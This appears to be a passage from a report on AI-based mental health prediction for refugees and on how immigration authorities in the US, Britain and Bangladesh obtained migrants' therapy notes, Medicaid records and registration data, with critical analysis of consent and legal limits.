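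The drawings in these studies are part of an organised exercise. *From Crayons to Code* proposes software that automatically codes drawings from a test in which children draw a person. But such software could also process pictures from a school or a camp's play area.

### Body signals

Kamińska (2023), in *Recognition of Human Mental Stress Using Machine Learning*, measured stress in 55 refugees in Poland, most of them Ukrainian and all but four women. They wore a virtual reality headset during sessions designed to reduce stress, while sensors recorded the electrical activity of the brain (EEG) and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Kamińska compared five kinds of model. The highest accuracy was 86.7% in one set of results, 82.3% in another and 67.7% in the third.

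The models estimated stress during a session, which is not the same as PTSD or depression. A healthy person may be tense because the headset is unfamiliar, and someone with PTSD may be calm for half an hour. The estimates could still help a therapist judge whether a relaxation exercise is working, but they do not show that sensors can identify the people in a refugee centre who need treatment.

People would notice that they were wearing such a headset, so secret use is unlikely. But they may think of it as a relaxation device and not realise that it also produces data about their state of mind.

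### Tweets and interviews

Written material is easier to collect in secret, and much of it is already public. Khatua and Nejdl (2021) used deep learning, or machine learning with large neural networks, to sort tweets by migrants and refugees by the problems they describe. Khatua (2025) used language models to summarise such tweets, then fed the summaries into a simulation that generated policy recommendations. According to the review, Khatua and Nejdl warn that people in asylum centres often lack internet access, so their problems are missing from the data.

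Both studies examine groups rather than identifying which individuals are depressed. As with the Cox's Bazar model, however, the same data could be used for either purpose. Tweets come with account names, so anyone who has collected them to study common problems could also use them to list people who seem distressed.

So and colleagues (2024) looked for symptoms in individuals by giving language models transcripts of interviews with North Koreans who had fled to South Korea. They asked the models to identify symptoms of PTSD, complex PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, and to summarise the symptoms and their causes. The researchers called this a pilot study and saw the approach as support for psychiatrists. They warned that relying heavily on the summaries could weaken the relationship between patient and therapist, since building trust takes conversation. Language models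 have improved a great deal since then, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

The biggest change is that predictions now take much less work. The survey models described earlier needed data from hundreds or thousands of people with known scores, but a general-purpose language model needs no such training. Anyone with a transcript can ask it to list possible symptoms, and it will produce a plausible answer whether or not anyone has tested it on similar people. Lawyers, aid workers and asylum officials hold long accounts of violence and loss that people gave for other reasons. The study by So and colleagues does not involve asylum interviews, but its method would work on them in the same way.

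*AI-Based Approaches to Refugee Mental Health Care*, which covers research up to June 2026, includes no later study in which a language model assessed the mental health of individual refugees. Two studies from 2025 used language models for other purposes. Ashqar tested whether they could judge the emotional tone of testimonies by Palestinian refugees, and found that they often missed the full emotional complexity of traumatic experiences. Shrivastava, Gupta and Arora (2025), in *Harnessing AI Agents to Advance Research on Refugee Child Mental Health*, had two small language models answer 50 questions about 16 documents. A third model graded the answers and gave the better of the two a score of 0.91 for relevance, which measures whether the answers addressed the questions, not whether any child was ill.

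Outside refugee research, Shrivastava and colleagues describe MentaLLaMA, an open-source language model that analyzes a person's social media posts for signs of mental illness and generates written explanations of its results. An explanation makes a result easier to check, but a fluent one can also make a wrong result more convincing.

### Emotion analysis by US immigration agencies

US Customs and Border Protection has bought Fivecast ONYX, software marketed as detecting emotions in social media posts. The technology news site 404 Media obtained documents about the product through freedom of information requests. According to 404 Media's *The A.I. Surveillance Tool DHS Uses to Detect ‘Sentiment and Emotion’*, the Australian company Fivecast advertises charts that track anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise in a person's posts over time. One example shows peaks in a target's anger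 and disgust in early 2020. ONYX can also collect everything available from an account, map the person's contacts and search for "risk terms and phrases" in several languages.

CBP spent about $3.4 million on Fivecast software in five purchases between August 2019 and September 2022. The agency told 404 Media that it used the software to analyse open-source information about travellers it believed might threaten public safety, national security or lawful trade and travel. These travellers can include US citizens. The documents show that CBP bought a product with emotion detection, but not how often its officers looked at the emotion charts or what they did as a result.

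CBP has made conflicting statements about whether it uses ONYX for vetting, the process of checking people before admitting them or approving an application. A CBP document from May 2023 says the software will enhance the agency's "vetting capabilities". When CBP published the document in April 2025, it told 404 Media that neither ONYX nor Dataminr, another monitoring tool, "is used for vetting or travel application processing". The agency did not elaborate, according to 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media*. CBP may have changed its practice after 2023, or it may have used "vetting" more narrowly in 2025. Neither statement shows what CBP does with the software in late 2026.

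Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, has asked contractors for something closer to a psychological assessment. During President Trump's second term, it sought a company to monitor online threats against its staff and buildings, according to a contracting document reviewed by The Intercept. The company would look for people with a "proclivity for violence", using "social and behavioral sciences" and "psychological profiles". It would also count negative references to ICE each week. When it flagged someone, it would try to identify them and provide details such as their address, workplace and possible relatives.

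ICE had not yet awarded the contract when The Intercept published its report. The document was nearly identical to one from 2020 that led to a $5.5 million contract with the company Barbaricum, so the wording about psychological profiles was not new. The stated purpose of the work was to protect ICE, not to decide who may stay in the country. The document does not explain how to build a profile. A contractor might treat signs of mental illness as signs of danger, but The Intercept does not report that any has.

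*The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) describes an earlier plan to use machine learning in immigration decisions themselves. ICE sought software that would predict whether immigrants would contribute to society or pose a threat, and give each applicant a red or green light. ICE dropped the request in May 2018 after protests, including a letter from 52 technology experts, but said it did so because no suitable product existed. It hired a contractor to supply 180 human analysts instead.

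None of these systems is documented as predicting a mental disorder. ONYX is supposed to detect emotions in posts, the ICE contractor was to predict violence, and the abandoned vetting software would have predicted a person's value or danger to the country. A chart showing months of sadness is not enough to identify depression, which also involves symptoms such as poor sleep and loss of appetite. Someone whose home town is under bombardment may post sad messages all year without being depressed, and a severely depressed person may post nothing.

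These documents and reports also don't describe any immigration decision based on a predicted mental health score. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the public learned about some of these tools only through leaks and information requests. The closest documented practice is screening people's opinions. The Intercept reports that the contractor Giant Oak searched for "derogatory" posts about the United States to inform immigration decisions under both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration.

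### Whether outward signs reveal emotions

Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told 404 Media that CBP should not be buying tools that rely on "junk science". The scientific objection is that outward signs do not reliably match inner states. People can be sad without sounding sad, and a flat voice may come from tiredness or from speaking a foreign language. Families and cultures also differ in how openly they show grief or anger. A model that is very good at recognising sad-sounding voices may therefore still misjudge who is sad.

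The training data can hide this problem because many collections of emotional speech are recordings of actors, who express feelings much more strongly than people do in ordinary conversation. A model that scores well on such recordings can still fail on a tired teenager in a shelter. The TraM researchers avoided part of the problem by asking participants how they felt after each task, instead of assuming that a sad picture had made them sad.

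The best reply is that a screening tool needs only an association that holds among the people it is used on, not a fixed link between expression and emotion. A high temperature is a good reason to examine a patient even though it does not show which illness they have. Researchers can test for the association by comparing the tool's results with clinical interviews, and if it is strong enough, the tool is useful.

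This reply works for an app like TraM's if someone carries out the comparison. A false alarm there leads to a conversation with a counsellor, who can correct it. The reply is much weaker for emotion analysis at the border. 404 Media's reports contain no test of whether ONYX recognises emotions correctly in the posts of refugees or other migrants, who may write in dialect, quote other people or joke about their situation. The government has also had trouble with simpler tasks. Sharma cites a 2017 report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security on four pilot programmes that used social media to screen immigrants. Some of the programmes could not reliably match accounts to applicants. A traveller who gets the wrong emotion score may never learn that it exists, and no clinician will interview them to check it.

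## Health and therapy records passed to immigration authorities

In the best-documented transfers of migrants' health data, immigration authorities in the United States and Britain obtained information that a health or welfare agency already held. None of these transfers involved prediction. One included therapy notes, and in two others the authorities mainly wanted addresses.

### Therapy notes of unaccompanied children

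The US Office of Refugee Resettlement (ORR), a child welfare agency within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), looks after children who arrive alone or whom officials separate from their families at the border. For about two decades, it required these children to see a therapist to help them deal with trauma. The journalist Hannah Dreier, interviewed in NHPR's *'Washington Post': Therapy Notes Are Being Used Against Migrant Children*, says the purpose of the sessions changed in 2017. The first Trump administration feared that gang members were crossing the border, and therapists now had to find out whether a child had a criminal history.

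Kevin Euceda arrived from Honduras that year, aged 17, and asked for asylum. A gang had taken over his home and made him sell drugs and act as a lookout. He fled when he was about to be told to kill someone. A young therapist, still working towards her clinical licence, told him that their conversation was confidential unless he talked about harming himself or others. He told her about the drugs, his grandmother's beatings and his fear that the gang would find him.

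ORR was the first to act on the therapist's notes. It sent Kevin to its highest-security facility, in Virginia, because the notes mentioned his time with the gang, according to *APA Condemns Use of Therapy Records in Immigration Cases*, an article on the American Psychiatric Association's response. The notes then passed through two federal agencies to ICE, which carries out deportations. Kevin expected to go free at his first court hearing, but ICE's lawyer handed the notes to the judge and cross-examined Kevin about what he had told the therapist.

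After his transfer to Virginia, Kevin stopped talking about his past in therapy and mentioned only his day-to-day feelings. He once said he felt as if he was going to explode. Another time he said he had thought about hitting another boy with a ball, but had gone to calm down instead. ICE used both remarks to argue that he was too dangerous to release, though a therapist might well count the second as progress. By February 2020 he had spent about two and a half years in detention, although he had won release twice and had won asylum. The notes therefore affected his detention more clearly than his asylum claim.

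In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025), Senator Ron Wyden links this use of therapy notes to an agreement that ORR made with ICE and Customs and Border Protection in April 2018. ORR was already sharing notes in 2017, so the agreement cannot have started the practice. But it widened the exchange of data by requiring ORR to collect and share information about the children, their sponsors (usually relatives who offer to take them in) and others in the sponsors' households. ICE arrested dozens of people who had come forward as sponsors.

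Dreier describes the sharing of notes as legal, partly because ORR has custody of the children and, like a parent, can request their records and pass them on as it sees fit. In Kevin's case, however, the government was both acting as his parent and trying to deport him. The American Psychiatric Association and the National Alliance on Mental Illness argued that the practice violated the Flores settlement of 1997, which requires HHS to provide detained children with mental health care and keep their clinical records confidential.

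ORR's parent agency said in 2020 that about 160,000 unaccompanied children had entered its care since 2017. It had received 262 requests for case files from several federal agencies, and ICE had obtained clinical notes in 46 cases. That is about one child in 3,500, so the practice was rare. But the count does not measure how often ICE used the notes in court, or how often ORR moved a child to a secure facility because of something said in therapy.

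The agency defended the sharing as a way to balance children's confidentiality with public safety when a child is a danger to themselves or others. Ordinary therapy has a similar exception to confidentiality, and Kevin's therapist had told him about it. But that exception is meant to prevent future harm, and much of what ICE's lawyer asked him about had happened in Honduras under pressure from a gang. A shelter can also respond to a real danger without giving notes to the lawyer arguing for the child's deportation. The agency added that it was up to ICE's lawyers whether to use privileged therapy material in court. ICE referred journalists' questions back to ORR.

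The American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee wrote that psychiatrists must not serve the state in ways that harm their own patients. It added that a government policy of sharing information does not change a physician's duty of confidentiality. The American Psychological Association also objected. But professional ethics could not have prevented the transfer in Kevin's case, because his therapist did not know her notes were going to ICE. She resigned when she found out.

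Congress restricted the use of information shared under the 2018 agreement, but only to protect certain sponsors and members of their households. HHS and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended the agreement in 2021. ORR's policy and a 2024 federal rule then barred ORR from disclosing mental health information, with limited exceptions. ORR also had to notify a child's lawyer before any such disclosure.

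By February 2025 Wyden was worried that ICE was getting around these limits. NPR had reported that ICE officers had access to ORR's database of unaccompanied children, and ORR's acting director was on loan from ICE. The database has about 2,000 fields for children and includes detailed notes and reports on their care. Wyden wrote that he could not tell whether ORR had broken the law without knowing what ICE could see. *President Trump's Attacks on Children*, a chronology by the Acacia Center for Justice, an advocacy group, reports that in March 2025 the administration removed the rule that had stopped ORR from giving sponsors' immigration status to enforcement officials.

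### The 2026 proposals on children's health forms

In July 2026 ORR proposed changes to its mental health and onsite health forms, including sharing children's health information with DHS in specific circumstances. Modern Action's *ORR is taking comments on migrant-child health forms and DHS sharing* (2026) gives 25 September as the deadline for comments.

A second proposal followed on 5 August, with comments due by 5 October. It would allow ORR to share health data when DHS has identified a child in ORR's custody for removal from the country. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ORR proposes changes to minor health forms to expand data sharing* (2026), the shared data would include the child's identity, diagnoses, allergies, medications and doses, and any need for isolation, special accommodations or limits on travel. The project lists the change as proposed. Changes to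 federal forms normally need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

Most of this list looks like a medical handover. Officers who put a child on a plane should know about a severe allergy or a need for daily insulin, because not knowing could endanger the child. The list does not mention therapy notes, but "diagnoses" could include PTSD or depression unless the final wording excludes them.

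An earlier ORR notice, *Submission for Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Review*, proposed sharing health data for a narrower reason. Some children arrived at ORR facilities ill, or needed urgent care soon afterwards, and nobody had warned ORR. The agency proposed giving DHS the child's name, symptoms and diagnoses so that DHS could investigate such cases and improve care. The August proposal would extend this sharing to children whom DHS is preparing to deport, using much of the same data for a different purpose.

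### Medicaid records

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, holds data on far more people. The states run it with the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), another part of HHS. Undocumented migrants cannot enrol in federal Medicaid, but their details can still appear in its records. Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) explains that emergency Medicaid pays hospitals for treating eligible patients regardless of immigration status, and that some states pay for care for people who do not qualify for federal funds. CMS (2025) explained in a notice that it receives information about immigration status because this affects which costs the states can pass on to the federal government.

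From at least 2013, ICE had a policy of not using Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. CMS told patients on its website that it used their personal information only to run its health programmes. CMS nevertheless began sharing the data on 13 June 2025, with a transfer covering California, Illinois and Washington, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services Announces Policy of Sharing Medicaid Data* (2025). A formal agreement followed on 9 July. The states suing HHS allege that it gave ICE direct access to databases with the records of more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

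Twenty states, later joined by two more, sued over HHS sharing Medicaid data with DHS for immigration enforcement. On 12 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) temporarily stopped HHS from sharing the plaintiff states' data for that purpose and DHS from using them. Judge Vince Chhabria saw nothing "categorically unlawful" in DHS obtaining data from other agencies, and he called the interest in immigration enforcement legitimate. But US agencies may not change their policies arbitrarily, and these agencies had apparently not considered how the change might disrupt Medicaid or whether to limit ICE to the addresses of people in the country illegally.

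This ruling gave patients only temporary protection, because the agencies could resume sharing once they had gone through a proper decision-making process. In November 2025 they published their reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) ruled again on 29 December, in an order with the same title. From 5 January 2026, CMS could give ICE the following details about people in the plaintiff states who were not lawfully residing in the country:

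- citizenship and immigration status
- address
- phone number
- date of birth
- Medicaid ID

The government's strongest argument rested on a federal statute that requires agencies to give DHS, on request, information in their records about the "identity and location of aliens in the United States". The states replied that DHS's right to request data did not give CMS the authority to share it. The judge disagreed, reasoning that this right would be meaningless if other agencies could refuse. He also found that health privacy and data protection laws did not block the transfer of these basic details.

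ICE also argued that the law typically requires noncitizens to give DHS this kind of information themselves, so DHS would get from Medicaid only what it was already entitled to know. ICE gave "little to no weight" to the fact that people in the country unlawfully had relied on the old policy. The judge described the agencies' documents as "hardly masterpieces" but, without deciding whether the policy was wise, found their reasoning good enough under a standard that gives agencies a lot of leeway.

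HHS gave a different reason in public. In *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (Helsel and Kottke, 2026), a spokesperson says the department acted lawfully to ensure that only people entitled to Medicaid benefits receive them. This would justify checking whether someone is eligible, but it is a weaker reason for giving their address to ICE, since emergency Medicaid can lawfully pay for the treatment of undocumented patients.

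The judge blocked the rest of the new policy because the agencies had not made clear what else they wanted to share or why. Government lawyers had given conflicting answers on whether ICE could obtain data about US citizens. The policy might even have covered sensitive medical information, which the judge found it "difficult to imagine the agency needing for any legitimate purpose". He also barred CMS from sharing the permitted details if it could not separate them from protected data. The order covers only data from the 22 plaintiff states, which do not include Texas or Florida.

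### The January 2026 transfers

CMS soon shared more than the order allowed. On 7 January 2026, it sent ICE a file with data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens, according to *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026).

The State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) includes the government's explanation. CMS had sent data on people its database listed as non-citizens. But many non-citizens live in the United States legally, including refugees and green card holders (permanent residents). In effect, CMS had used non-citizenship as a stand-in for unlawful presence, which is harder to determine and can change.

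The states had asked the government to confirm that it would leave lawful residents' data alone. Its lawyers replied in February that a green card or visa was "not completely determinative" of whether someone was in the country legally. Two weeks later they wrote that ICE was still working out how the data matched the wording of the December order. They said ICE had not loaded the data into any system its officers used, and that they had asked ICE to quarantine the data. In March they promised that ICE would delete the data it had received since the order.

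The timing of the Minnesota file raised a further concern. On 9 January DHS and US Citizenship and Immigration Services began re-examining the status of 5,600 refugees in the state who did not yet have permanent residence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.H.A. v. Bondi* describes how ICE arrested one refugee on the way to work on 18 January. Neither this summary nor Joffe-Block's report links the operation to the Medicaid file, so the timing may be a coincidence.

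The National Health Law Program (2026) said in an April lawsuit that HHS and CMS had still not disclosed the full scope of the sharing. At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to pause its use of the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). Chhabria warned there that the government could not use the information if it could not be careful enough. In late May, after officials admitted the January errors, he temporarily stopped CMS from sharing data with ICE for immigration enforcement.

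Deleting the data proved difficult. In July the Justice Department admitted that CMS had accidentally sent ICE the 7 January file again while sharing data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the new copy and said nobody had used it for law enforcement. A day later, a broader search found about half a dozen users who still had copies of the January file. An ICE official told the court that technical problems made it hard to promise that the agency had found every version.

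ICE had also given the data to Palantir, a data analytics company. Palantir operates ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of non-citizens who may be subject to deportation. When the states asked how the government had ensured that its contractors deleted the data, it replied that it had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and had since deleted it there. A transcript also shows what appear to be ICE staff asking Palantir to delete the file. Neither step proves that Palantir deleted the data, because deleting a file from a chat does not remove downloaded copies. Palantir did not immediately answer Joffe-Block's question about this.

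These accounts also contain no evidence that the Medicaid data ended up in ELITE, or that ICE used the January file to arrest anyone. The government said in February and March that the data were not in ICE's enforcement databases, which may well be accurate. But CMS can lose control of patients' data without the data being in one of those databases.

The Justice Department asked the judge to let ICE receive data about more people, potentially including all immigrants without permanent status. On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE could not access the Medicaid data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about giving ICE the data of people with temporary protection, including those covered by a programme for people who came to the country as children. "They are here lawfully," he said. He ordered the states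 and the government to agree on the scope of his injunction, as Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* also reports.

In a separate case, however, a New York judge refused to block an HHS plan to share data on aid recipients with other agencies, including DHS. The non-profit organisations challenging the plan had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. Protection can therefore depend on who sues and what evidence of harm they have.

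### NHS patient data and the Home Office

The British government tried a narrower form of sharing. Under an agreement that took effect in January 2017, the Home Office, which handles immigration, could request details of people it had lost contact with. NHS Digital, which held national patient data for England, could supply non-clinical details such as a person's last known address and date of birth. It did not supply diagnoses or doctors' notes.

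Ministers argued that such details were among the less private kinds of data, and that people who use a taxpayer-funded service should not expect the government to keep that data from other departments. The House of Commons Health Committee called for the sharing to stop, objecting that patients give their address to a doctor in confidence and that the NHS normally breaks that confidence only for serious crimes.

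In May 2018 the government said it would limit the sharing to people facing deportation for serious crimes. It withdrew the agreement that November, while the charity Migrants' Rights Network was challenging it in court. Unlike in the Medicaid case, the main limit came from political pressure rather than a court order. A later government could therefore try to negotiate a new agreement, but would probably face the same objections.

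### How a prediction could reach the same authorities

These cases concern what patients said, what clinicians wrote and where people lived, and none involved a model's estimate of anyone's mental health. But if an agency stores a prediction in a person's file, anyone who obtains the whole file also obtains the prediction.

ICE could use a prediction in a child's ORR file much as it used Kevin's therapy notes. If a model rated a boy at high risk of harming himself or others, ICE's lawyers could cite the score as evidence of danger, as they did with Kevin's remark about the ball. Kevin's remark at least included the fact that he had gone to calm down, whereas a score of 0.8 contains no such context. The boy's lawyer would need to know how the model worked to challenge the score properly.

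Under the December order, CMS could not lawfully give ICE mental health predictions from the plaintiff states, because predictions are not among the five details the order permits. The January transfers, in which CMS selected the wrong people, show how such a rule can fail. If CMS selected the wrong database columns, it could send predictions along with the addresses. Deleting the predictions afterwards might not help much, since anyone who kept the underlying answers and the model could calculate them again.

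An arrangement like the British one could harm a person flagged by a model, even though it would not transfer the prediction itself. If a model prompts a clinic to contact an undocumented migrant, the clinic will probably record a current address and phone number. Immigration officers could then use those details to find the person.

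## Data collection and consent in humanitarian agencies

In a refugee camp, aid agencies rather than hospitals or insurers hold much of the information about residents. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* for Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh lists what its staff record at registration: names, ethnicity, family members, addresses, education, disabilities, special protection needs, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. UNHCR may also tell other aid organisations about vulnerabilities it has identified. Even if a refugee's file contains nothing about depression, a health worker or someone else could use the name and address in it to visit that person because of a model's score.

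Refugees have little power to keep their details out of humanitarian agencies' files. An undocumented migrant in California can avoid Medicaid, at some risk to their health, but a family in Cox's Bazar that avoids registering loses its food rations.

### Immunity from national law

UN agencies are largely outside national data protection law. Under a 1946 convention, national courts normally cannot hear claims against them, and governments may not search their archives. UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) expressly preserves this immunity. A national regulator therefore cannot fine UNHCR for a leak, and a refugee harmed by one cannot normally sue it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also has immunities in many countries. The checklist in *Basic principles of data protection*, a chapter of its handbook for humanitarian organisations, covers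 compliance with local privacy laws only "if applicable".

Immunity can also protect refugees. A court may be able to force a local charity to give the police its client list, whereas UNHCR can refuse such an order. But immunity does not protect copies that UNHCR has given to the host government or to a partner organisation that has no immunity.

Within UNHCR, the 2022 policy takes the place of a data protection law. Refugees have the right to see, correct and in some cases delete their data, and to object to its use. UNHCR can refuse these requests for several reasons, including its own "overriding operational needs". A refugee can complain to the official responsible for the data and then ask a committee to review the case. The committee, which has at least one outside member, makes a recommendation to the High Commissioner, who heads UNHCR and makes the final decision. Possible remedies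 include deletion of the data, an end to its processing and a written apology, but the policy rules out financial compensation.

### Legal bases other than consent

UNHCR's policy defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and clear indication" of agreement. Consent is only one of six grounds on which the agency may process personal data. The others are a contract with the person, someone's vital interests (or a child's best interests), investigations and legal claims, UNHCR's mandate, and an overriding legitimate interest of the agency. The ICRC has also published legal bases for cases where an organisation cannot obtain or assume consent.

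Grounds other than consent exist mainly because consent means little when people need the help on offer. Someone who will go hungry without a ration card has no real choice about giving their name. Consent can also be impossible, as when a patient is unconscious or the agency is looking for a missing person. An agency that relies on its mandate takes responsibility for weighing the risks, instead of leaving that to a refugee who cannot check where the data will go. It should still explain what it is doing and give people a chance to object.

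Justifying data processing by UNHCR's mandate is more honest than asking people for consent they cannot realistically refuse. But the mandate is a very broad justification, because UNHCR's policy accepts processing that is necessary for the mandate or "otherwise enables" it. Almost anything that makes aid more efficient could qualify.

The policy would probably allow UNHCR to run a model like the one from Cox's Bazar on its own data without asking anyone's permission, because finding people who need care fits the agency's mandate. New uses of data must be compatible with the original purpose, but the policy counts scientific research and the long-term provision of assistance as compatible. The policy restricts automated decisions that harm people only if no human reviews them, so the restriction would not apply if a health worker decided whom to visit. UNHCR would still have to add safeguards,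 because the policy treats health data as sensitive, and tell people the purpose of the processing. It would also have to assess the impact first if the risks to people's rights were likely to be high.

UNHCR's *Guidance on the Protection of Personal Data of Persons of Concern* (2018) has separate sections on seeking consent from children and from people with mental health conditions. Prediction makes the second section harder to apply, because an agency that uses a model to find people with depression does not yet know who may need extra help deciding whether to consent.

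### The registration of Rohingya refugees

The best-documented dispute over consent in a humanitarian database began in 2018. Bangladesh had already registered the Rohingya who fled there from Myanmar the year before, but it wanted more detail. It signed a data-sharing agreement with UNHCR in January, and the two began a joint registration in June. Refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food, health care and other services. Bangladesh also used the data to send lists of refugees to Myanmar, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return.

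Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 refugees and 20 aid workers, analysts and other observers. Of the refugees, 23 said they had believed that the registration was only a count and a way to get the Smart Card and services. One of them later found that "yes" had been ticked on his receipt in a box allowing UNHCR and Bangladesh to share his data with Myanmar. He said nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The remaining refugee said staff had asked for his permission, but "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card".

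By early 2021, Bangladesh had given Myanmar lists of at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had not helped draw up the lists, but confirmed that those sent from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration in analogue form, such as thumbprint images.

UNHCR gave a different account in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021). It said staff asked each family separately whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar, counselled people in their own languages and confirmed the answer at least twice before taking a signature. It also said families who refused received the same card and services as everyone else. The refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said they had not signed any form.

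The interviews cannot show how common these experiences were. Myanmar had approved 21 of the 24 refugees for return, compared with about 42,000 of the 830,000 people on the lists. People who had successfully refused would not have been on the lists, so the sample would largely miss them. The refugees were also describing conversations from two or more years earlier. But UNHCR, which could have supported its account with figures, did not tell Human Rights Watch how many people had refused. It put the number of Rohingya in Bangladesh at about 880,000, so if Bangladesh left those who refused off the lists, few can have refused. That is surprising, because Rohingya refugees had protested in November 2018, partly out of fear that the registration would lead to forced returns.

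UNHCR's public statements added to the confusion. In September 2018 one of its officials said on a Rohingya radio programme that the Smart Card had no connection with repatriation. The official said that Bangladesh would give Myanmar limited information about people's identities and home villages, but did not say that this would include photographs or thumbprints, or that Myanmar would use it to assess who could return. UNHCR later said that its staff had consistently mentioned that the data might be shared, and that checking people's eligibility to return was separate from any actual return.

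There is a problem with the consent, whoever remembers the conversations correctly. UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering them. UNHCR's own 2020 guide to refugee status decisions requires consent to rest on a clear understanding of "implications and consequences". A refugee who ticked "yes" without hearing what Myanmar might do with the data did not have that understanding. UNHCR's policy also required a data protection impact assessment before such a transfer. The agency acknowledged that it had not done a full one, although it had done several smaller risk assessments.

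UNHCR's best argument is that sharing the data could help the Rohingya go home. Myanmar denies most of them citizenship, and few have papers proving they lived there, so verification could support their right to return. Many refugees wanted to return once it was safe. That is a reason to offer verification to people who want it, but UNHCR could have done so at a separate appointment after they had received their cards. Human Rights Watch recommends keeping verification separate from registration for the cards, ideally with a firewall between the databases.

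The refugees had good reason to fear being sent back, since Bangladesh had forced Rohingya to return in the 1970s and 1990s. The 21 people on the approved lists went into hiding in other camps. As of June 2021, Bangladesh had not forced any Rohingya in the camps to return, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm from the data sharing. Whether fear and flight count as harm depends on the definition, but an interruption in regular care would matter for someone with PTSD.

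### What happened to the data later

Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021, so anyone who agreed to share their data in 2018 had agreed to give it to a different government. Refugees who withdraw consent now cannot make Myanmar delete the data. Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026) reports that the military government has verified 308,797 people as former residents, out of 828,824 names submitted by the end of July 2026. UNHCR had hoped verification would achieve this recognition, but Myanmar also says it has identified 4,241 people on the list as involved in terrorism. They may now be in danger if they return, whether or not the accusation is true.

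In 2025 another dispute arose over refugees who had lived in two older camps since the early 1990s. UNHCR and Bangladesh required everyone aged five or over to provide fingerprints and iris scans. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that 300 to 400 families who refused lost their food aid. (Biometric Update's headline, *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list*, gives the figure as 400 refugees, not families.) Some refugees feared that Bangladesh or Myanmar would receive their data. They also objected that the new identity cards would not describe them as Rohingya.

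UNHCR said biometrics prevent fraud and help keep donors' confidence when money is short. These are real concerns, since a family that registers twice takes food from others. But an agency can investigate suspected fraud without stopping the rations of everyone who refuses a scan. UNHCR also said the families still had access to health care, but a refugee representative told The Diplomat that clinics had turned people away for showing their old documents, and neither side gave figures.

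UNHCR told Biometric Update that it does not share Rohingya biometric data with Myanmar. That may be literally true, but it is incomplete, because UNHCR had collected data with Bangladesh, and Bangladesh had passed some of it to Myanmar.

The *Privacy Notice* no longer presents registration as a matter of consent. It gives UNHCR's mandate as the legal basis, and also mentions public order, security and a Bangladeshi data protection ordinance from 2025. Refugees may object to the use of their data, but the notice states clearly that doing so may in some circumstances lead to deregistration and the loss of protection and assistance. The right to object therefore offers little protection to the people who depend most on aid.

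The notice says that UNHCR and Bangladesh will share data with Myanmar only if UNHCR judges conditions suitable for return and the refugee has made an informed decision to go back. It attributes this commitment to the 2018 agreement between UNHCR and Bangladesh. Yet Bangladesh had sent most of the names to Myanmar by early 2021, while UNHCR considered conditions there unsafe. Perhaps the two sides did not think the commitment covered eligibility checks, or perhaps Bangladesh broke it. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it could not release the agreement without Bangladesh's permission, so outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

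Under changes planned for 2026, more parts of the Bangladeshi government will be able to consult the data through a new database. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists seven bodies, including the home ministry, the passport and immigration department, the telecommunications regulator and the Election Commission. The changes are supposed to let refugees buy SIM cards legally, but also to stop them from using citizenship documents irregularly or appearing on voter rolls. According to bdnews24.com's *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025), the Election Commission had been asking for access for months to compare fingerprints and detect Rohingya who tried to register as voters.

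UNHCR stresses that the government will not receive any new categories of data. But who can see the data, and why, matters at least as much to a refugee. A fingerprint given to collect rice may now help an official find out that the refugee holds a Bangladeshi passport. As with Medicaid, a database that helps people obtain a service can also be used to enforce rules about citizenship. These documents describe identity data and do not mention therapy notes or mental health predictions.

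### Research on the ethics of humanitarian data

The Rohingya case is unusually well documented, but researchers have raised similar concerns elsewhere. *Ethical implications related to processing of personal data and artificial intelligence in humanitarian crises* (Kreutzer, Orbinski and colleagues, 2025) is a scoping review of peer-reviewed studies published between January 2010 and August 2024. A scoping review maps what researchers have discussed instead of estimating the size of an effect. The team searched 20 databases, found 16,200 records and kept 218 studies, 75 of which discussed people who had fled a crisis. They sorted the concerns into 22 ethical issues.

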